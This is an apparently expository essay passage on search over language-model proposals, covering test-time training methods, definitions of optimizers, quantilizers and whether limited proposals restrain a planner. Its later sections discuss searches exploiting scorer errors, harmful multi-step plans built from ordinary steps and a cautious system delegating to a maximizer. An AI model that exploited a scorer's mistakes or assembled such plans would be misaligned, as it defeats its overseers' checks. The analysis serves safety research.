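where α is the sum of P(z) · (e^(R(z)/β) − 1) over the sampled answers z, R(z) is the reward and β controls the size of the update. Suppose the sampled correct answers together have a probability of 20%, and the update doubles their weight. Then α is 0.2, and an unsampled correct answer falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,200. This also makes it less likely to appear in the next round, and every further update that misses it lowers its probability again.

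The formula assumes that training on one answer affects other answers only through this rescaling, so it excludes the transfer between problems that could make training reach further. It also leaves out GRPO's penalty on wrong samples, which frees some probability for other answers.

Hong and colleagues drew 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-7B and trained the model on them for 300 steps. The two most probable correct answers to each problem became about 1.6 times as probable, while the two least probable fell to about 0.3 times their original probability. On problems with at most two correct answers among the 64, those correct answers fell to about 0.4 times their original probability.

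This doesn't quite test the formula, because the rare answers were in the pool used for training, while the formula describes answers that an update leaves out. The experiment also tracked the probability of particular texts. A text can become less probable while the same solution, worded differently, becomes more probable, so these figures don't measure how far p fell for any problem.

Hong and colleagues propose an alternative called ARTS, which leaves the proposer unchanged and trains a separate scorer with 1.5 billion parameters. The scorer learns from sampled solutions with extra branches. A correct ending counts as 10 and a wrong one as 0.1, and the score of a partial answer is the sum of the scores of its observed continuations. A step with one correct and one wrong ending therefore gets 10.1, while a step with two wrong endings gets 0.2. The aim is to give a high score to any step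 that has led to a success, even if most attempts from that step fail.

Despite its name, the reported results don't come from a tree search. The frozen model writes 16 whole answers, and the scorer picks one.

| Method | MATH-500 | Problems the GRPO model failed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the base model's answers | 57.7% | 2.7% |
| Standard step scorer, best of 16 | 73.8% | 1.7% |
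| ARTS, best of 16 | 74.6% | 6.9% |
| GRPO-trained model, one answer | 74.7% | 0%, by selection |

ARTS matches the trained model on the full benchmark, but it needs 16 answers and a scorer, while the trained model needs only one answer. Hong and colleagues don't report how well the trained model would do if the scorer chose among 16 of its answers. A perfect scorer would have reached 88.6% with the base model's 16 answers, so ARTS achieves a little over half of the improvement possible from selection.

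The hardest subset favours ARTS by design, since it contains exactly the problems the trained model failed. Any other model would probably solve a few of them. The paper doesn't give the subset's size, but the percentages fit 58 problems, with four correct for ARTS, one for the standard scorer, and 11 for which the base model had sampled a correct answer. If so, the trained model missed 58 of the 500 problems in 16 tries and the base model missed 57, so the trained model must have solved about ten problems that the base model missed, almost as many as the 11 that only the base model solved. Testing on only those ten would have made training look just as superior.

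Hong and colleagues also tested ARTS on problems where only one or two of the 16 answers were correct. It chose a correct one 27.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random choice. This is better evidence that the scorer can recognise uncommon solutions, though the model produces a correct answer in around 1 in 10 attempts, so these are far from the rarest cases.

The paper also gives two factors for how much search increases the chance of finding a rare solution. The factor is K^H for a full tree with K branches at each of H steps, and K for K whole answers. With K = 4 and H = 10, the first is about a million and the second is 4. The experiments used 16 whole answers, so their factor could be at most 16.

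### Training on one problem during the search

*TTT-Discover*, the system described in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trains a model on the one problem it is trying to solve, whereas ordinary training prepares a model for many future problems. Its developers used gpt-oss-120b and drew 512 solutions in each of 50 rounds, or 25,600 in total, at a cost of about $500 per problem. After each round, the system updates a small set of added weights and uses a variant of AlphaGo's PUCT rule to choose earlier solutions for the model to improve. The variant ranks a solution by its best descendant, while AlphaGo used the average result.

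The training goal also favours exceptional results over a good average. It weights each solution by e^(βR), where R is the solution's score and β is a positive number that the system adjusts. If three solutions score 0.5 and a fourth scores 1, the fourth gets 98% of the total weight at β = 10, compared with 40% if each solution were weighted by its score.

The researchers compared TTT-Discover with the best of 25,600 samples from the same model. On the mathematics and biology tasks, they also ran the evolutionary loop OpenEvolve for the same number of samples. TriMul is a calculation used in protein-structure prediction, and programs for it are scored by their running time on an Nvidia H100 chip. The biology task is to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells.

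| Task | Better if | Best human | Best-of-25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul, microseconds | lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | not run | 1,161 |
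| Programming contest, geometry | higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | not run | 567,062 |
| Programming contest, planning | higher | 847.7 million | 772.4 million | not run | 848.4 million |
| Single-cell noise removal, blood cells | higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover beat best-of-25,600 on every task, by a wide margin on TriMul and a very small one on Erdős's problem. On that problem, plain sampling also beat the best human result and OpenEvolve. The lead over OpenEvolve is harder to interpret because, as the researchers caution, OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many of its answers were cut off by the token limit. A loop with shorter prompts might have done better.

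A further test on TriMul separates the effect of training from the effect of reusing earlier solutions. The table gives the running time, in microseconds, of each version's best program.

| Training | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| On the average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Favouring the best solutions | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training hardly helped when the model had to start over each time. Reusing earlier results without training cut the running time by 61%, and adding the specialised training cut it by another 42%. On this task, training therefore improved a search that built on its own results, but could not replace that search. The researchers note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions. Each figure also comes from the best program in a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

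### Stored lessons instead of new weights

A model can also keep what it learns from the search as text. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026). Their method, TTME, removes the training from TTT-Discover and adds a written memory. Every two rounds, the unchanged model reads recent results and updates two collections. One holds up to 24 short guidelines, such as how to avoid a programming error that has made earlier solutions fail. The other describes ideas that have improved a score and the conditions in which they work.

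The model then chooses a stored idea for each earlier program it is about to improve and writes an instruction for applying that idea. It writes half of the new programs using this instruction and the other half using only the guidelines. An idea found in one line of search can therefore spread to another. All the results below come from gpt-oss-120b.

| Method | Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
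|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse only | 0.380945 | 1.505966 | 0.953682 |
| Reuse and training | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| Reuse and stored lessons | 0.380862 | 1.502745 | 0.960784 |

Stored lessons also did better than training when both used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and on three problems in ThetaEvolve, another system that trains during the search. With Qwen3-8B, stored lessons needed 83% to 85% less computation than training and about half the running time, counting the extra calls for maintaining the memory.

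The evidence that memory beats training is weaker than the evidence that it beats reuse alone. Liu and colleagues ran the memory and reuse-only versions themselves but took the training scores from the original papers, so the runs may differ in other ways. Memory also requires extra calls beyond those for the 25,600 solutions, and the ThetaEvolve comparisons use a single random seed. Memory's lead over training is only about 4% of training's improvement over reuse alone on the first autocorrelation inequality, compared with 20% and 31% on the other two problems.

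With Qwen3-8B, combining training with memory did worse than memory alone on both problems tested. On the second autocorrelation inequality, the combination scored 0.9441, slightly below the 0.9448 for memory alone. Liu and colleagues had the trained model maintain the memory as well as write the programs, so training may have made it worse at summarising lessons, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

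If the result holds up, a model with fixed weights can reach solutions this good when its prompts contain the right lessons. Storing lessons from the search in the weights would then matter less, at least for problems where a page of advice can express them.

### Training a small model to guide a larger one

*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) reports evidence in favour of training. In its system, Guidance-TTT, a small model suggests how to change an earlier program, and a larger model with fixed weights writes the new version. Only the small model learns from the scores, so the larger model receives better instructions as the search continues.

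The researchers used Qwen3-8B to give suggestions and GLM-5.2 to write the programs, with 3,840 programs per run. One task, scored from 0 to 100, was to write a program that packs irregular pieces tightly. The score was 91.89 when Qwen3-8B was trained and 84.85 when it stayed fixed. On TriMul, training reduced the running time only from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds.

Another version gave the trained small model information about a second earlier program. Its packing score was 82.12, lower than the untrained model's, but its TriMul time improved to 1,167 microseconds. A modest change to the prompt therefore had about as much effect as training did. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of either effect is chance.

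When Jiang and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B to write the packing programs itself, it scored only 41.63. Much of that gap must come from no longer having GLM-5.2 write the programs, so the result doesn't show that training a model to make suggestions is generally better than training it to write solutions. A fairer comparison used gpt-oss-120b to write the programs in both cases. Training only the small adviser gave a score of 83.19 for about $120, while training gpt-oss-120b directly with TTT-Discover gave 83.72 for about $283.

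Neither experiment compares the trained adviser with a written memory like the one Liu and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues' version without memory still reused earlier programs, while the fixed adviser in Guidance-TTT received only short summaries and scores. Training could help more when the adviser has no organised record of what has worked. Running each method several times on the same tasks with the same models would test this directly.

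All these methods also rely on scores that distinguish better failures from worse ones. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* states that its method works only with continuous scores, and names pass-or-fail problems as the most important direction for future work. If a model has a 1 in a million chance of producing a proof in a single sample, 25,600 independent samples have about a 2.5% chance of including it. When the checker only accepts or rejects, training has no better attempts to reinforce until one succeeds. A written memory could still record error messages from failed proofs, but all five problems that Liu and colleagues tested had graded scores.

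## Is a search over bounded proposals a general-purpose optimizer?

Every search in the previous sections combines a proposer with a scorer, and an engineer can replace the scorer without changing the model. This suggests that the combination could be used to pursue any goal that someone can write a scorer for. Writers on AI safety have long debated what makes a system an optimizer and what makes an optimizer general. They mostly had other systems in mind, but their definitions also apply to a language model inside a search.

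### Four definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not the results it gets. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search, although the person who designed it was one.

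By this definition, a language model combined with a best-of-N program and a test suite is an optimizer. It searches through the sampled answers, and the test suite is its explicit objective. Even best-of-2 qualifies, because the definition sets no minimum for how well the search works. The case is less clear if the scorer is another language model prompted to rate answers, since part of the objective is then in that model's weights, where nobody can read it.

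Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. A *selection* process tries many possibilities, gets feedback on each and outputs one. A *control* process gets a single attempt, like a heat-seeking missile correcting its course in flight. Best-of-N is a simple filter, which Demski considers a weak form of selection because it makes only one pass. An evolutionary loop is more powerful because it selects repeatedly. A single sample from a reasoning model is closer to control, since the model can't erase a bad step, though it can write that the step was wrong and try another.

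Demski's typical selection process can also test any possibility on demand, but a search over a language model's proposals can test a program or proof only after the proposer happens to write it. The proposer determines what the search evaluates next, and each evaluation uses resources. Demski describes this kind of choice as control inside a selection process, because a good search algorithm has to find its target in few tries.

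*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint's example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate partway through, the program still arrives at the right answer.

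An evolutionary loop can pass a similar test. If someone replaces its best program with a worse one, the loop can improve that program again. A scored beam search that keeps one path can't recover if someone swaps its partial answer for a dead end, because it continues from there. VGB, which can undo earlier steps, may back out. In each case, the search succeeds only from starting points where the proposer sometimes offers an improvement, so the range of those starting points depends on the proposer.

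The fourth definition is about generality. Wentworth calls a process *general-purpose search* if it takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not solve every problem. Its main property is that one can *retarget* it by giving it a different goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes that researchers do this inside a trained neural network by locating its internal search, if it has one, and connecting it to a goal of their choice. In an outer search, the goal is a function in the program, so nobody has to locate anything.

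The first definition therefore clearly covers a model inside a search. The fourth may also cover it, depending on how far the search can go when someone changes the goal.

### Measuring optimization in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes measuring how much optimization went into a result as the base-two logarithm of 1/p, where p is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the result. Each additional bit halves p. If one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, the result represents 10 bits of optimization, and if one in a million is, it represents 19.9 bits.

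The figure depends on the baseline. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what "a million random tries" means in this definition. For a language model, two natural baselines are random strings of tokens and the model's own samples. Suppose a task calls for a text of 1,000 tokens, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and 10^1,000 of the 10^5,000 possible texts are correct. A random string is correct with a probability of 1 in 10^4,000, so a correct answer represents about 13,288 bits. If the model writes a correct answer once in 1,024 samples, it supplies all but 10 of those bits, and search has to supply those 10.

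The proposer's own output is the better baseline for measuring what search adds. Against that baseline, the best of 1,024 samples represents about 10 bits of optimization. If no two samples tie, the average is 10.8 bits, but a single sample already averages 1.4 bits by luck, so the search adds about 9.4 bits. Choosing the best of 1,024 samples can make an answer at most 1,024 times as likely as a single sample would, which is exactly 10 bits. The table applies this upper limit to problems with ten steps.

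| Search | Steps generated | Most bits it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 whole answers | 80 | 3 |
| Best of 1,024 whole answers | 10,240 | 10 |
| One path, choosing among 8 candidates at each step | 80 | 30 |

The third search can add up to 30 bits because each of its ten choices can add up to three. Reaching 30 requires perfect step scores and a solution in which every step is improbable. In the earlier examples with a perfect step scorer, this search added about 24 bits when each correct step had a probability of 1/8. It added only 4.4 bits when the solution had nine easy steps and one hard step that the proposer got right once in 1,000 tries.

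One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure leaves out the number of tries. Another distinguished the power visible in a result from the effort a particular search needs to produce it. In the table, for example, the last search can add three times as many bits as best-of-1,024 with less than 1% of the steps. In a more extreme case, the simplified version of Dawkins's program takes about 2,900 tries to reach its target line, which represents 133 bits relative to random characters. The same number of independent tries would add at most 11.5 bits.

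A search can achieve many bits on one task without being general-purpose. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires good results on many kinds of task with limited resources. For example, a chess program can choose extremely rare moves and still be useless for any other task.

### Changing the goal by changing the scorer

The best argument for calling these searches general-purpose is that the same model and search program can serve different goals. An engineer who has been searching for fast sorting programs can search for ones that use little memory by replacing the timer with a memory meter. Best-of-N will then select different programs, without any retraining of the model. It can even reuse the samples from the first search, because it scores answers only after they are finished.

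How well this works depends on how often the old prompt leads the model to write answers that meet the new goal. Suppose 1 in 200 programs written for speed also needs very little memory. Best-of-1,000 with the memory meter then has a 99% chance of finding one. If only one program in a billion meets the new goal under the old prompt, best-of-1,000 succeeds at most once in a million runs. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asks for the new goal may raise the chance that a single sample meets it to one half, a gain of about 29 bits. Best-of-N would need roughly 700 million samples from the old prompt to match that.

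Commenters on Wentworth's proposal raised the same difficulty for searches inside a network. One argued that a model could plausibly consider ten plans, or even a million, and choose the best, but that the result would depend mostly on which plans it generated, so changing the goal used to rank them might achieve little. The commenter added that a classical search such as A* needs a new *heuristic*, its estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, as well as a new goal. In a language-model search, the step scorer plays the role of the heuristic, so a search over partial answers may need a new step scorer as well as a new outcome checker and a new prompt.

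Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a strong chess program. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its search procedure would still work, but its rules for judging positions would not, because they estimate the chance of winning. Someone would also have to recompute its tables of solved endgames.

Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance between two points is a useful estimate of the length of the path between them, wherever the start and the exit are. A program can derive such heuristics automatically by ignoring some of a problem's constraints, in this case the walls, and solving the easier problem. Wentworth also expects a general search to divide a problem into parts and call itself on each part, which requires it to accept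 many different goals.

Language models fit both descriptions to some extent. Writing valid Python or legal proof steps is useful for almost any goal in those fields, so much of what the proposer contributes remains useful when the scorer changes. But the prompt also steers the model towards particular kinds of answers, as the expert hints for circle packing did. The search can optimize for a very wide range of goals if the prompt counts as part of the system and the engineer may rewrite it, but with a fixed prompt it is limited to goals towards which the model's proposals already make some progress by chance.

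### An experiment that changes only the scorer

Researchers could measure how far changing only the scorer redirects a search. They would need a task with two goals that code can score exactly, such as writing a sorting program that is fast or one that is short. They would write one prompt for each goal and a neutral prompt that describes only the task, then run each prompt with each scorer, using the same model, sampling settings and budget.

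The most useful test is to keep the prompt for goal A and measure the score on goal B when only the scorer changes. Suppose the programs score 40 on goal B when the prompt and scorer both target A, 55 when only the scorer changes to B, and 70 when both change. Changing the scorer alone then achieves half of the improvement from changing both. Repeating the experiment with more and less similar goals would show how quickly this share declines as the goals diverge.

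For best-of-N, the researchers need only one set of samples per prompt, because they can score the same answers for both goals. They can also predict the result from the share of answers that meet goal B. A step-by-step search or an evolutionary loop needs a new run for each scorer, since the scores affect what the model generates next. These runs would be more informative, because a loop might start with programs that barely serve the new goal and gradually move towards it, even though the instructions still describe the old one. The researchers would have to keep the name of the new goal out of the feedback, since including it would in effect change the prompt.

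Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use a set-up that could serve for such a test. They keep a large model frozen and steer it with two small models, one tuned towards the desired behaviour and one untuned. Their greedy search favours text that is much more probable under the tuned model than under the untuned one. The large model therefore needs no training for the new goal, and a different pair of small models would change the goal. The method aims at text that people prefer, which a large model probably writes fairly often anyway, so its success is only weak evidence that it could reach goals requiring text the model rarely writes.

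Studies of evolutionary loops usually change several things at once. Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, which is impressive evidence that people can retarget the whole system. But a new problem requires new instructions and a new starting program as well as a new score, so their results don't show the effect of changing the score alone. Gideoni and colleagues also changed both the score and the range of allowed solutions when they reformulated the uncertainty inequality. They note that such loops are in theory an open-ended search through all possible programs. In practice, people decide which solutions are allowed, what expert knowledge goes in the prompt and how solutions are evaluated, and the loop changes none of these. Gideoni and colleagues therefore call current systems a confined form of open-ended search.

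### Completeness

A search is *complete* if it always finds a solution when one exists. Sharon notes that classical algorithms such as A* are complete under suitable conditions. A* repeatedly extends the path whose cost so far plus estimated remaining cost is lowest. Its guarantee depends on a function that lists every possible next step, so the search can't leave out the only one that works.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token reasoning steps, which is too many to list. Sharon compares sampling a few of them to *partial expansion*, a classical technique that generates only some of the next steps at a time. A program that samples eight steps and never samples more isn't complete, because all eight may be wrong.

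Sampling more steps later restores a weaker guarantee. Sharon notes that expanding the same partial answer again produces different steps. If the sampling rule allows some complete solution, and the program keeps sampling new steps after every partial answer, its chance of success approaches 100% as the budget grows. Plain repeated sampling with a reliable checker has the same property, and so does generating random characters and checking them. The guarantee doesn't help if the search would take too long to be practical. It also doesn't let the program conclude that no solution exists, as an exhaustive search of a finite list would.

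Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University developed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes whole plans and external programs check them. If a plan fails a check, the model receives the criticism and proposes another. The checks can ensure that every accepted plan is valid, but the method finds a valid plan only if the model proposes one.

In Thought of Search, a method from IBM researchers, the model writes two functions for an ordinary search program to use, instead of proposing the steps of the solution itself. One function lists all possible next states, and the other checks whether a state is the goal. In the Game of 24, the first function would combine any two of the remaining numbers in every allowed way. The program can then try every sequence of steps, so it finds every solution, including ones the model would almost never write itself. For this to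 work, the model must be likely to write correct code.

A mistake in that code can make the search incomplete without any visible sign. For example, the only way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 / (3 − 8/3). If the function leaves out divisions that don't give a whole number, the search misses this solution and wrongly reports that there is none. A person can find such a mistake by testing the function on a few problems with known answers. After that, the same function works for all games of this kind.

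Thought of Search works only if the possible steps are few enough to list and search. With 50 possible moves at each of 20 steps, there are about 10^34 sequences, and the program again needs a good heuristic to find a solution in time. For an open-ended proof, where the next step may be a new definition, a complete list would be useless even if a program could generate it. In a related approach, LLM+P, the model translates the problem into a formal language for a classical planner. Sharon writes that this is effective but requires a well-structured problem and gives up the model's flexibility on open-ended tasks.

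### Adding random proposals

Another way to widen a search is to replace some of the model's proposals with random ones. If the search chooses uniformly among A possible steps a fraction ε of the time, every step has a probability of at least ε/A, however rarely the model proposes it.

Mixing random steps into the model's proposals works well when the number of possible steps is moderate and the step scorer is good. Suppose a proof requires one of 10,000 known lemmas, and the model proposes the right one once in a billion tries. If half of the proposals are random lemmas, the right one appears about once in 20,000. With a perfect scorer, the search finds this hard step 50,000 times as fast, while the other steps take at most twice as many proposals as before.

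Without a step scorer, the reduction in an answer's probability from random proposals multiplies across steps. If half of the proposals at each step are random, an answer with ten steps that are all easy for the model becomes up to 2^10, or about 1,000, times less likely. It would then be better to use random proposals rarely. With ε = 0.01, ten easy steps remain at least 90% as likely as before, and the hard lemma appears about once in a million proposals, still 1,000 times as often as with the model alone.

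Random tokens are far less useful than random lemmas. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, every token in the vocabulary has a probability of at least 1 in 100 million. But 63% of 1,000-token answers then contain at least one random token, which usually damages the text. The random tokens still don't make it practical to find a missing idea that takes 20 unusual tokens to express, because they guarantee only a 1 in 10^160 chance of writing it.

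Sharon describes less drastic alternatives. The search can penalise candidates that repeat earlier ones, or list the legal moves in the prompt for the model to choose from. Asking the model for five different proposals in one answer is less reliable. Models tuned to human preferences tend to repeat a few ideas, so the proposals often vary less than five independent samples would.

### Quantilizers and bounded harm

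Limiting how far a search can depart from its proposer can also be useful. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to a system that always takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions people would usually take. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top share q, weighted by their base probabilities.

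MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post that introduces Taylor's work, gives the main guarantee. With q = 0.1, the expected cost of relying on the quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times as high. The reason is the same as for other forms of reweighting. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If c(y) is the harm that y causes, and is never negative, then

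expected harm of the search ≤ largest reweighting factor × expected harm of the proposer.

Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample. If one sample in a million from the proposer is harmful, best-of-100 returns a harmful answer at most once in 10,000 runs, even if the scorer always gives harmful answers the highest score.

A quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-N under the same limit. *When to use quantilization* explains another of Taylor's results, that if no action may become more than t times as likely as in the base distribution, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score. With a limit of 100, a quantilizer's choice lies on average at the 99.5th percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 99th for best-of-100. An engineer can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 10,000 samples and picking one at random from the best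 100. Each of the 10,000 samples has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being picked, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely.

Step-by-step search has a much weaker guarantee, because with m candidates at each of H steps it can multiply a plan's probability by as much as m^H. Suppose a harmful plan consists of ten steps, each with a probability of 1/4. The proposer writes the whole plan only about once in a million tries, although no single step looks unusual. Best-of-8 returns the plan at most once in about 130,000 tries. If a step scorer always mistakenly prefers the harmful step, a search with eight candidates per step returns the plan 35% of the time, while generating about as much text as best-of-8.

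MIRI's post notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where such choices accumulate. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that a program can compute the best policy in polynomial time, assuming that harms are independent. A simple case shows why this kind of assumption matters. If each step causes its own harm regardless of the others, and the proposer chooses each step independently, choosing among eight candidates at each step raises the expected total harm at most eightfold, however many steps there are. If the harm comes from the combination of steps, as in the ten-step plan, the factors from each step multiply.

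The guarantee also depends on how rare harmful samples are in the base distribution. If one sample in 50 is harmful, a limit of 100 samples guarantees nothing. Feeding results back into the prompt weakens the guarantee too, because the factor of N holds only for a fixed prompt.

Programs that run their own search cause a further problem. MIRI's post discusses the worry that a cautious system might build a maximizer to do its work. A quantilizer avoids this if handing the task to a maximizer is a bizarre action under the base distribution. But for a language model that writes code, handing off the task is often ordinary, since calling a numerical optimiser is a natural way to pack circles. The limit on reweighting then applies to the choice of program but not to what the program finds.

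### Do limited proposals restrain a planner?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, holds that considering only a limited number of proposals restrains a planner. Turner distinguishes a planner that chooses among the plans it happens to think of from one that looks for whatever plan gets the highest score. An ideal maximizer would find every mistake in its scorer, because the highest-scoring plan may be one that exploits a mistake. A planner with few proposals would usually not encounter that plan.

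The arithmetic of best-of-N supports this for small budgets. If one proposal in 100,000 gets the top score by exploiting an error in the scorer, a search that takes the best of ten samples selects such a proposal in about one run in 10,000, while a search over 100,000 samples selects one in 63% of runs. The search avoids these exploits because the model rarely proposes them and few samples are drawn, so this protection weakens steadily as the budget grows.

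One reply is that limiting the proposals restrains useful plans just as much as harmful ones. If a search can't raise the probability of any plan more than a hundredfold, it will rarely find a brilliant plan with a probability of 1 in a million. The limit reduces harm more than usefulness only if the proposer is less likely to suggest harmful plans than useful ones. That may well be true of a model whose training has discouraged harmful suggestions, but it depends on the model rather than the search.

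Another reply to Turner's argument is that a harmful plan can consist entirely of ordinary steps. If the plan contains a step that the proposer generates once in a million tries, a search with eight candidates per step will include that step at most about eight times in a million, however strongly the scorer favours it. But the ten-step plan in the earlier example contains no such step, and the search found it easily. Turner's argument is therefore strongest for harmful plans that require an idea the model rarely proposes, and weak for those that a scorer can assemble from ordinary steps.

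Training on the results can gradually remove the restraint. Suppose engineers draw eight answers per problem, keep the best, train the model until it produces the selected answers as often as the search did, and repeat this ten times. Each round can make a particular answer at most eight times as likely, but after ten rounds the limit is again a factor of 8^10, or 30 bits. To keep Turner's restraint, an engineer has to limit the product of all these factors. For example, the engineer could choose among eight candidates at only two of the ten steps, which limits the total factor to 64, and not train on the results.
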